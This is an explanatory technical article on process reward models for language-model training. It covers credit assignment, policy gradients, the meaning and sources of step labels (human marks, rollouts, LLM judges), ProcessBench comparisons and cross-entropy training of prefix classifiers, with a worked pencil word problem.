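# Process reward models: credit assignment for partial sequences in language model training

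## Partial outputs, rewards and the credit assignment problem

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's unfinished output, such as the first three lines of a mathematical solution or the first ten actions of a program that operates a website. Developers use these scores to choose between candidate answers and, during training, to work out which parts of an output to reinforce. More commonly, only the finished output is scored. A checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the finished code, and gives the whole output a single score.

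A single score for a whole output doesn't show which parts earned it. Marvin Minsky raised this problem in 1961, asking "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens with this quotation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does, call this the credit assignment problem, and PRMs are one answer to it.

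### An output as a chain of prefixes

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The prompt together with the text so far is the prefix, so every output is a chain of prefixes, each one token longer than the last. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$ and $\pi$ for the model:

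$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Text generation fits well into reinforcement learning's framework of states, actions and rewards. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, take the prefix as the state, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the next token as the action, $a_t = y_t$. The policy is the language model, which chooses each token. Only this choice is random, since the next state is always the old prefix with the chosen token appended. The reward is zero at every token except the end token, which receives the reward for the whole output.

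Single tokens are mostly too small to judge, so PRMs usually score steps. A step is a line or paragraph of reasoning, and the formalism still applies if one treats each step as a longer action. For an agent (a language model that calls tools or clicks through websites), a step is one turn, made up of the model's output and the environment's reply. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) points out that this reply involves chance, and that the written log may omit facts that affect the result, such as the contents of a file the agent never opened. Two identical logs can then have different chances of success, and any score that depends on the log alone averages over those chances.

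### Reward, return, value and advantage

The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has compact formulas for the two kinds of reward. An outcome reward depends on the final answer only, and a process reward adds up scores for the steps $z_1, \ldots, z_K$:

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{the final answer is correct}\}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}}(x, z_{1:K}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x, z_{1:k})$$

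The return from step $k$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_K$$

Other applications of reinforcement learning often discount later rewards, so that they count for less. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language model training usually leaves out this discount. Without it, if the only reward comes at the end, the return is the same at every step, so it can't be used to distinguish one step from another.

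The value of a prefix is the return one can expect from it when a given policy writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G \mid s\,]$$

When the outcome reward is 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that the policy $\pi$, starting from the prefix, reaches a correct final answer. We call this the success probability and call $\pi$ the continuation policy. It depends on both the prefix and the continuation policy, so the same half-finished proof may have a success probability of 0.9 when a strong model continues it and 0.1 when a weak one does.

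The state-action value $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving the rest to $\pi$. The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

It measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average at that point. Appending a step leads to exactly one new prefix, which simplifies matters under an outcome reward. If one counts the value of a finished output as its outcome, 0 or 1, then $Q$ for step $k$ is just the success probability of the prefix that ends with step $k$. Writing $s_k$ for that prefix and $s_0$ for the prompt:

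$$A_k = V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1})$$

Suppose a model is given this word problem: "A school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, gives away 20 pencils and divides the rest equally among 4 classes. Each class puts 3 pencils in reserve. How many does each class have left to hand out?" The correct answer is 16, but in the four-step solution below, the model makes a division error in step 3 and ends with 15. The success probabilities are invented, but one could estimate such values by having a continuation policy finish each prefix many times.

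| Prefix ends with | Text of the step | Correctness label | Success probability | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | | | 0.50 | |
| Step 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 pencils | 1 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Step 2 | 96 − 20 = 76 remain | 1 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Step 3 | 76 ÷ 4 = 18 per class | 0 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
| Step 4 | 18 − 3 = 15, so the answer is 15 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The outcome label, the mark for the finished solution, is 0. The correctness labels are 1, 1, 0, 0. Step 4 gets a 0 even though 18 − 3 is 15, because the label applies to the prefix and the prefix contains a false 18. The success probability after step 3 is 0.15, because the model goes back and repairs the division in 15 of 100 continuations. Step 4 adds no new mistake, but it lowers the success probability from 0.15 to 0 because it commits the solution to an answer and rules out the repair. Correctness and advantage are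 therefore different quantities, even though they mostly agree in this example.

The four advantages add up to −0.50 because the intermediate values cancel in the sum of the differences $V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1})$, leaving the outcome minus the success probability at the prompt. The policy had a 0.50 chance of success and failed, so the advantages divide a loss of 0.50 among the steps. For a successful solution to the same problem, they would add up to +0.50.

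### What one final reward does to good and bad steps

Training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)]$. The parameters affect this expectation through the probabilities of the outputs, and the rule $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient of a probability into something one can estimate from samples. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the result splits into one term per token. This is the policy gradient:

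$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, R(x, y) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the parameters to make one token more likely after its prefix. The factor in front, which is the same for all tokens, determines how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards. In practice, one subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward to reduce variance, such as the average reward for that prompt. Han and Hu give the proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the output in question.

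For the pencil solution, the reward is 0 and a sensible baseline is 0.50, so every token gets the weight −0.50. The update makes the correct multiplication in step 1 less likely, with the same weight as the false division in step 3. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes nearly the same case, a five-step solution with a logical error in the third step, where outcome-based training may penalize the entire sequence. Training can also reinforce an error. Suppose the model writes the same first three steps but corrects the division in the fourth: four times 18 is only 72, so each class gets 19, which leaves 16. That answer is correct, so every token gets +0.50, and the training reinforces 76 ÷ 4 = 18 along with the correction.

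The gradient is still correct on average. Of 100 solutions that begin with step 1, 60 succeed and 40 fail, so the average weight on the step is 0.6 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 0.50 = +0.10, exactly its advantage. (For later steps, the average differs from the advantage by an amount that is the same for every possible next step at that prefix, and this amount cancels for the same reason that a baseline does.) But the individual weights are noisy. They are either +0.50 or −0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.49 around the mean of +0.10, so it takes about 96 solutions containing step 1 before the mean lies two standard errors above zero, and a model seldom writes the same step that often.

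Someone who knew the success probabilities could use +0.10 as the weight from the first sample onward. The general form of the policy gradient allows the factor multiplying each token's term to be the total reward, the return from that token on, or the advantage. Lambert, following earlier work by Schulman and colleagues, lists the advantage as the choice with the lowest theoretical variance, if it can be computed accurately. Nobody knows the success probabilities in practice, so most of the difficulty is in computing the advantage accurately.

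As outputs get longer, a single reward has to cover more tokens. Zhang puts a typical solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a hard mathematics competition. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. When such a task fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. *Forge*, MiniMax's account of how it trains its agents, describes attributing credit to particular tokens or tool calls within a text of 200,000 tokens as "statistically fragile". *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites increasingly sparse rewards as the reason step-level supervision has become a central technical problem in the field.

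One established remedy is a critic, a second network that learns to estimate the value of every prefix while the policy trains. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method in the early years of training chatbots on human preferences, works this way and so gives each token its own advantage. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn accurate values for all tokens from a reward that usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) cites both burdens in introducing Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and compares each output's reward with the rest of the group:

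$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Under outcome rewards, every token of output $i$ gets the same $A_i$. If half of a group solves the pencil problem, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, and each token of the failed four-step solution gets −1. GRPO thus avoids the computation a critic requires, but loses credit assignment within an output.

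Comparing outcome rewards within a group also provides no training signal when every attempt fails, because each reward then equals the group average. Fan and colleagues counted such groups in the first iteration of training a small model on two agent benchmarks. All attempts failed for 9 of the 16 tasks on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and for 14 of the 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Many of the failed attempts contained useful steps, such as opening the right fridge, but the outcome reward did not distinguish these from the other steps.

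### Models that score finished and unfinished outputs

Where no automatic checker exists, or where a checker cannot judge single steps, developers train a model to supply the score. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from finished outputs with outcome labels and estimates the probability that an output is correct. A PRM takes the prompt and the first $k$ steps and returns a score for that prefix. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the basic version as

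$$r_k = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, z_{1:k})\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network's raw output and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the failed pencil solution a perfect ORM returns 0. A perfect PRM returns four numbers, but which four depends on what its labels stood for: 1, 1, 0, 0 if they marked correctness, or 0.60, 0.75, 0.15, 0.00 if they recorded success probabilities.

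In practice, people use these names more loosely than the definitions suggest. Lambert notes that many ORMs, although their labels come only from the final answer, make a prediction at every token, which makes them look much like a critic. Some PRMs also come close to a critic because their labels come from rollouts, which are sampled completions of each prefix. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the kind of data from the kind of model. Process supervision is data that reveals the reward of each step, while outcome supervision reveals only the total, and neither PRMs nor ORMs strictly require the matching kind of data.

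The simplest way to use an ORM or a PRM is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. One samples N outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. An ORM's score can be used directly, but a PRM's step scores must first be combined. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the model's probability that every step is correct.

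The line of work began in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues trained "verifiers" to predict whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, then compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. Lambert traces the term "outcome reward model" to that paper. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on harder mathematics and released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Since then the work has moved towards agents. Of the 56 credit assignment methods that Zhang collected from January 2024 through July 2026, 31 concern agents wholly or in part, 21 concern reasoning, and 4 concern multi-agent systems. By December 2026, Fan and colleagues were using a general-purpose model that answers yes/no questions as a process reward model for household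 and shopping agents, without training it on step labels.

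## What a prefix label means and where labels come from

Most PRMs do learn from labelled steps. The labels usually look the same, a number from 0 to 1 after each step, but their meaning differs from dataset to dataset. For the failed pencil solution, there are three reasonable ways to fill in the numbers:

| What the number means | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: the step follows from what precedes it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
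| Correctness: the prefix contains no error so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Success probability: the chance of a correct final answer | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Step 4 is a valid subtraction, but it is incorrect because it follows the false division. Validity and correctness both depend only on the text, so a mathematician's marks still hold after a developer switches to a stronger continuation policy. Success probabilities must be estimated again after the switch.

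Researchers use "PRM" both for models that predict correctness and for models that predict success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term for models that judge correctness and call a model that predicts success a value model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also restrict it to correctness but acknowledge the other usage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, instead define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which is success probability.

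### Where correctness and success part

Suppose the continuation policy solves an olympiad problem in 2 of 100 attempts. A first step that only introduces notation hardly changes the chance of success. The step is correct, so its correctness label is 1, but its success probability is about 0.02 because the problem is hard and the policy is weak.

Conversely, a flawed prefix can still lead to the right answer. The policy may correct the mistake, as it does in 15 of 100 continuations of the false division. A second error may also cancel the first, or the answer may not depend on the false statement.

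Solutions that reach the correct final answer often contain errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for errors in solutions by twelve open-source models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, it was 32.2% and 51.8%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. But the share rose with difficulty for all twelve models, so a correct answer is the weakest evidence of correct steps on the hardest problems, where step labels would be most useful.

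### After the first error

In one ProcessBench problem, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then applies a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and arrives at cos(−28°). The next paragraph of the solution rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, because cosine is an even function.

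Two careful annotators would probably disagree about whether that paragraph is correct, and either could defend their mark. It states a theorem and follows from the line before, but it is part of a derivation that went wrong one paragraph earlier, about an angle that should never have come up. Zheng and colleagues avoided the question by asking only for the earliest error.

Labelling the prefix instead of the step gives a definite answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context, and they count a prefix as erroneous if it contains such a step. Writing $e_k = 1$ for a prefix of $k$ steps that contains an error and $e_k = 0$ for one that contains none, we get

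$$e_{k+1} \ge e_k$$

because appending text cannot remove what is already there. A solution with $K$ steps therefore has only $K + 1$ possible rows of correctness labels, one for each position of the first error and one for no error. The pencil solution has 5 possible rows, where independent labels on four steps would allow 16. The position of the first error contains all the information.

Success probability has no such restriction. If the policy $\pi$ writes the next step $z$, the value of the current prefix is the average over the prefixes that might come next:

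$$V(s_k) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid s_k)\, V(s_k, z)$$

So whenever some possible next steps lower the success probability, others must raise it. For example, the success probability after the false division is 0.15. Suppose the policy corrects the division in its next step 15% of the time and then always succeeds, and otherwise continues to a wrong answer. The success probability after that step is either 1 or 0, and its average is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.15, the same as before the step.

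This strict definition of correctness handles self-correction badly. If a solution contains "76 ÷ 4 = 18" but later fixes the error and reaches the right answer of 16, every prefix that includes the error is still labeled 0. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main definition. But reasoning models are trained to try an approach, drop it and try another, so the strict rule would assign the label 0 to a lot of good work in their outputs. One could count only errors that the solution has not yet withdrawn, but then a label could return from 0 to 1, and any method that relies on the inequality above would no longer be justified.

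### Human marks

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral.

The main text and the appendix define "neutral" somewhat differently. In the main text, it covers ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix's labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. Under both definitions, the labels reflect usefulness as well as correctness. A correct step is marked negative if it is unreasonable and may be marked neutral if it leads nowhere. Lightman and colleagues got their best results when they counted neutral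 steps as positive, which brings the labels closer to plain correctness. Zheng and colleagues also counted them as positive when they trained a PRM on this data.

In the first phase of the project, labellers compared several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions then got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions, and the task ended at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping there. It simplifies the comparison with outcome labels, since both kinds of label then contain the same information about a correct solution. It also limits the labelling work, because labellers who can't rely on the final answer have to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether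 a solution is correct.

Because labeling stops at the first error, every labeled step follows a prefix without errors, so validity and correctness never disagree in this data. A PRM trained on it learns the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is right, which justifies the product that Lightman and colleagues use to rank solutions. The PRM's scores for steps after the first error are extrapolations.

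Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method of solving the problem. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers used further test questions during the work to identify labellers whose quality slipped. The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the researchers discarded test questions and unfinished tasks.

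Because this work is expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, which they retrained between rounds. Each of these solutions exposes a mistake in the PRM. This selection also makes the dataset unusual, since only 14.2% of the solutions reach the correct answer although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

Human marks are not perfectly reliable either. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them checked each solution at first, and a fourth and fifth were added if needed until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8% of the flawed solutions, and agreed that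 there was no error in 80.1% of the correct ones. Labellers with less training and no reference solution presumably do worse on problems this difficult.

### Rollouts

Math-Shepherd replaces the human labeller with computation. A continuation policy, which Wang and colleagues call the completer, finishes each prefix $n$ times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

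$$y_k^{\text{hard}} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{at least one rollout is correct}\}, \qquad y_k^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of correct rollouts}}{n}$$

The soft label estimates the probability of success. The hard label is usually meant to estimate correctness, on the theory that only a sound prefix can lead to the right answer.

This theory usually fails for the pencil solution. The success probability after the false division is 0.15, so at least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%, which gives the flawed prefix a hard label of 1. In the olympiad problem, where the success probability is 0.02, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, which gives the harmless first step a 0. More rollouts make a hard label of 1 more likely in both cases, which corrects the olympiad label but makes the pencil label wrong more often. As the number of rollouts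 grows, the hard label converges to 1 for every prefix with a nonzero success probability, whereas the soft label converges to the success probability itself.

Wang and colleagues observed the same thing. They marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with four rollouts agreed with 86% of their marks. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to false positives. The 86% figure is weaker evidence for rollout labels than its common use suggests, because the margin of error with 160 steps is about five points either way and GSM8K is the easiest of the usual test sets. They also built the actual training data with a different setup, using eight rollouts and a 7-billion-parameter completer. The labels got much worse when they removed the 160 steps' questions from the completer's training data, so good labels seem to require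 a completer that has already seen the questions.

The procedure is cheaper than hiring experts but still takes a lot of computation. Math-Shepherd has about 440,000 solutions. Even if each had only five steps, eight rollouts per step would require nearly 18 million completions.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a method that uses fewer rollouts by searching only for the first error instead of testing every prefix. OmegaPRM takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs eight rollouts from its midpoint. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps splitting the remaining part in the same way until a single step is left. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes 4 rounds and 32 rollouts, compared with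 128 for testing every piece.

Binary search works only on a sorted list. Correctness labels are sorted, because they consist of some number of 1s followed by 0s, but rollout labels may not be. Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives, so at least one rollout must succeed from every sound prefix and none from a flawed one. In the pencil solution, the search would first test the prefix ending in step 2, find successes, and move on to step 3. There, with a probability of 73%, at least one rollout repairs the division, and the search wrongly places the error in step 4. On the olympiad problem, the rollouts from a sound midpoint will probably all fail, so the search will look for the error in the first half, where there is none. One wrong label can therefore misplace the error for the whole solution, whereas it would affect only one step if every prefix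 were tested.

To limit the damage, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy for the policy. This removes the worst cases, but it also narrows the range of problems the PRM is trained on. They also saved all rollouts in a tree and started new searches from them, preferring rollouts that had reached a wrong answer from a prefix with a high success rate. With the same amount of computation, they obtained 15 million labels, 75 times the 200,000 from exhaustive testing, and trained on a random tenth of them. They leave open how much the remaining noise harms the PRM.

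*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) refines the search by starting where an error is likely instead of at the midpoint. This is possible because, in 22,000 failed solutions, the position of the first error depended strongly on the difficulty of the problem. The change saves some rounds but relies on the same assumption.

All of these methods need a known final answer, but some tasks allow a more direct check. The 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues covers FOVER, which labels steps using formal verification tools such as the proof assistant Isabelle, and CodePRM, which derives step labels from running code. A formal checker tests whether a step is valid without predicting whether it will lead to a correct answer, but the step must first be written in a language the checker can process.

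### A test for locating errors

ProcessBench can be used to compare label sources. It contains 3,400 solutions, 400 to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a model has to identify the first erroneous step or indicate that there is none. If it picks a different step, its answer is counted as wrong. A PRM's answer is usually the first step with a score below a threshold such as 0.5.

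With $a$ for the accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ for the accuracy on correct ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a model can't do well by approving or rejecting everything. A model that approves every solution has $a = 0$ and scores 0, even though it is right about every correct solution. Researchers usually report the average of the four $F_1$ scores as a percentage.

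ProcessBench measures correctness, so a model that predicted success probabilities perfectly could still score poorly on it. The scores warrant caution because they show only how well a model trained on a given set of labels finds errors, and PRMs have other uses.

### Judges and agreement filtering

A general-purpose language model can also provide labels by checking a solution step by step. This method needs no rollouts and, in principle, no known answer. The model looks for errors directly, so its labels are meant as correctness labels.

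Language models used as judges tend to be lenient. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to label training data and also tested it on ProcessBench. It accepted more than 90% of the correct solutions in each of the benchmark's four sets, but located only 62.8% of the errors in GSM8K solutions and 36.6% of those in Omni-MATH solutions.

The main experiment compares four PRMs that differ in their training labels. Two were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from the judge and the other with labels from rollouts. The other two were trained on Math-Shepherd's data and on PRM800K. The last column gives the average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

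| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average $F_1$ | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge (new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

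Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data, although all of them concern MATH problems. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. Rollout labels were better on grade-school problems, and the judge's labels were about twice as good on the two olympiad-level sets. The PRM trained on rollouts may have done worse there because it rejected many correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, it accepted only 54.4% of them, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. This would be expected if it had learned from the rollout labels to mark down correct steps in hard problems. But rollout labels don't always have this effect. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and located only 4.0% of the errors.

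The contrast is greatest for the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but a flawed step, where labels for correctness and labels for success disagree. Averaged over the four sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

The order is nearly reversed in the best-of-8 column. The PRM trained on the new rollout labels comes first, and the one trained on human labels beats only the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N checks only the final answer, so a PRM is penalized for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps. The explanation is plausible, but the order is not strong evidence for anything, because the four averages lie within 1.6 points of each other and all are below the 66.2 obtained by taking the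 most common of the eight answers.

Best-of-N results are another sign that the labels differ in meaning. Ranking solutions by the last step's score worked better than multiplying all the scores with rollout labels, but multiplying worked better with human or judge labels. This makes sense because the success probability at the last step already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying success probabilities counts the same doubt several times.

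Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, which suggests combining them. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods located the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A PRM trained on the filtered solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

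The filter also changed which kind of rollout label worked best. On 3 million unfiltered solutions, hard and soft labels gave similar results. On the 1.5 million left after filtering, hard labels were clearly better. Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels did better on a small test set of their own, with 70.1% accuracy on individual steps compared with 63.3% for hard labels. If the aim is to detect errors, the result after filtering is easier to explain, because a soft label of 0.3 on a sound step trains the PRM to treat that step as flawed. Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which required more than one of the eight rollouts to succeed. Performance fell as they raised the threshold, so labeling sound steps as wrong seems to have done more harm than labeling flawed steps as correct.

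Agreement filtering requires a judge and rollouts for every solution, then discards more than half of the solutions. It can't remove errors that the judge and the rollouts both miss. It probably also discards many sound solutions to hard problems, because the rollouts fail even though the judge correctly finds no error. Still, the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered data reached average $F_1$ scores of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, well above the 56.5 from training on human labels. Both were trained on much more data than PRM800K contains, so these scores don't show that filtered labels are better than the same number of human labels.

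Gadetsky and colleagues label steps without known answers, rollouts or human marks. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and use the probability that a language model assigns to each sign to score every possible position of the first error. The model scores many solutions in one long text, with earlier ones serving as examples for later ones, and a PRM then learns to predict the positions with the highest joint score. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the $F_1$ score on Omni-MATH from 26.6, for the same model judging each solution separately, to 39.8. The researchers had to correct for the fact that the joint score can become very high when all solutions in the batch get the same label, whatever their actual errors. They acknowledge that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors.

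PRMs trained on filtered labels have held up well. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared PRMs on ProcessBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the model family that Zhang and colleagues had released twenty months earlier, still had the best overall result. The paper's new method beat it only on MATH, by 4.2%, and a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very poorly. The comparison covers only PRMs. General-purpose models that reason at length before giving a verdict were already ahead of them in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and the best PRM in the same test, which was trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5.

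## Training a model to classify prefixes

Whatever the source of the labels, developers nearly always build the PRM in the same way. They take a pretrained language model, insert a special marker $\langle m \rangle$ after each step, and train the model to output a probability at every marker:

$$x,\; z_1,\; \langle m \rangle,\; z_2,\; \langle m \rangle,\; \ldots,\; z_K,\; \langle m \rangle$$

Standard language models are causal, meaning the computation at each position uses only the text up to that position. A single pass over the solution therefore gives all $K$ scores, and the score at the $k$-th marker depends only on the prefix that ends there. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that this matches how PRMs are used in search, when the later steps don't exist yet. Later steps also can't change earlier scores, so if step 6 contradicts step 2, the score after step 2 stays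 the same.

To get a probability, developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small classifier. Gadetsky and colleagues use a two-layer network that turns the model's internal state at each marker into two numbers, $l_1$ for "correct" and $l_0$ for "incorrect". The score is

$$r_k = \frac{e^{l_1}}{e^{l_0} + e^{l_1}} = \sigma(l_1 - l_0)$$

The classifier could produce a number at every token, but the usual practice is to mask out all positions except the ends of steps (*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, 2025).

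### What cross-entropy teaches

The standard loss is binary cross-entropy. With $y_k$ for the label on the $k$-th prefix:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, y_k \log r_k + (1 - y_k) \log (1 - r_k) \,\big]$$

Suppose a PRM gives the failed pencil solution the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correctness labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The four terms are then 0.105, 0.223, 0.357 and 0.223. The third is the largest because 0.3 is furthest from its label.

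To see where this loss leads, fix one prefix $s$ and imagine labelling it over and over. The labels may vary, since annotators disagree and rollouts are random. If a fraction $q$ of them are 1, the average loss for a score $r$ and its derivative are

$$\ell(r) = -q \log r - (1 - q) \log (1 - r), \qquad \ell'(r) = \frac{r - q}{r(1 - r)}$$

The derivative is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the loss has its only minimum where the score $r$ equals $q$, the conditional probability $P(y = 1 \mid s)$ that the label is 1 given the prefix.

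The same proof covers soft labels because the loss is linear in $y$. Averaging the loss over many labels replaces $y$ with its mean, so the prediction that minimizes the loss is $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s]$. When the label is the share of successful rollouts, this mean is the success probability. Using fewer rollouts makes the labels noisier but doesn't change their mean.

The score thus means whatever the label meant. The same network and loss lead to quite different scores for the two prefixes discussed earlier, the false division and the harmless first step of an olympiad problem:

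| Label | Ideal score | False division | Olympiad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Probability that the prefix contains no error | 0 | 1 |
| Soft, eight rollouts | $V(s)$ | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Hard, eight rollouts | $1 - (1 - V(s))^8$ | 0.73 | 0.15 |

This result assumes a flexible enough network and unlimited data. In practice, almost every prefix occurs only once in the training set, so the network has to generalise from similar prefixes. Where it can't distinguish sound steps from flawed ones, it minimises the loss by predicting the share of those steps labelled 1. Most steps in PRM800K are correct, so a PRM trained on it will lean towards rating a step correct when it is uncertain.

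Squared error, $(y - r)^2$, has the same minimum as cross-entropy but a different gradient. With respect to the network's raw output, the derivative of cross-entropy is $r - y$, and the derivative of squared error is $2(r - y)\,r(1 - r)$, which is close to zero when the network is confidently wrong. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, trained PRMs with each loss on Math-Shepherd's data. They used each PRM to select one of 128 solutions to each competition problem, and cross-entropy gave accuracy 1.8 to 3.6 points higher for each of three policies.

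### A distribution over the first error

Since the position of the first error fixes all the correctness labels, one can also have the PRM predict that position. Let $v_k$ be the predicted validity of step $k$, the probability that it is right if all earlier steps are. The first error falls on step $j$ if the steps before it are valid and step $j$ is not:

$$P(j) = (1 - v_j) \prod_{k<j} v_k$$

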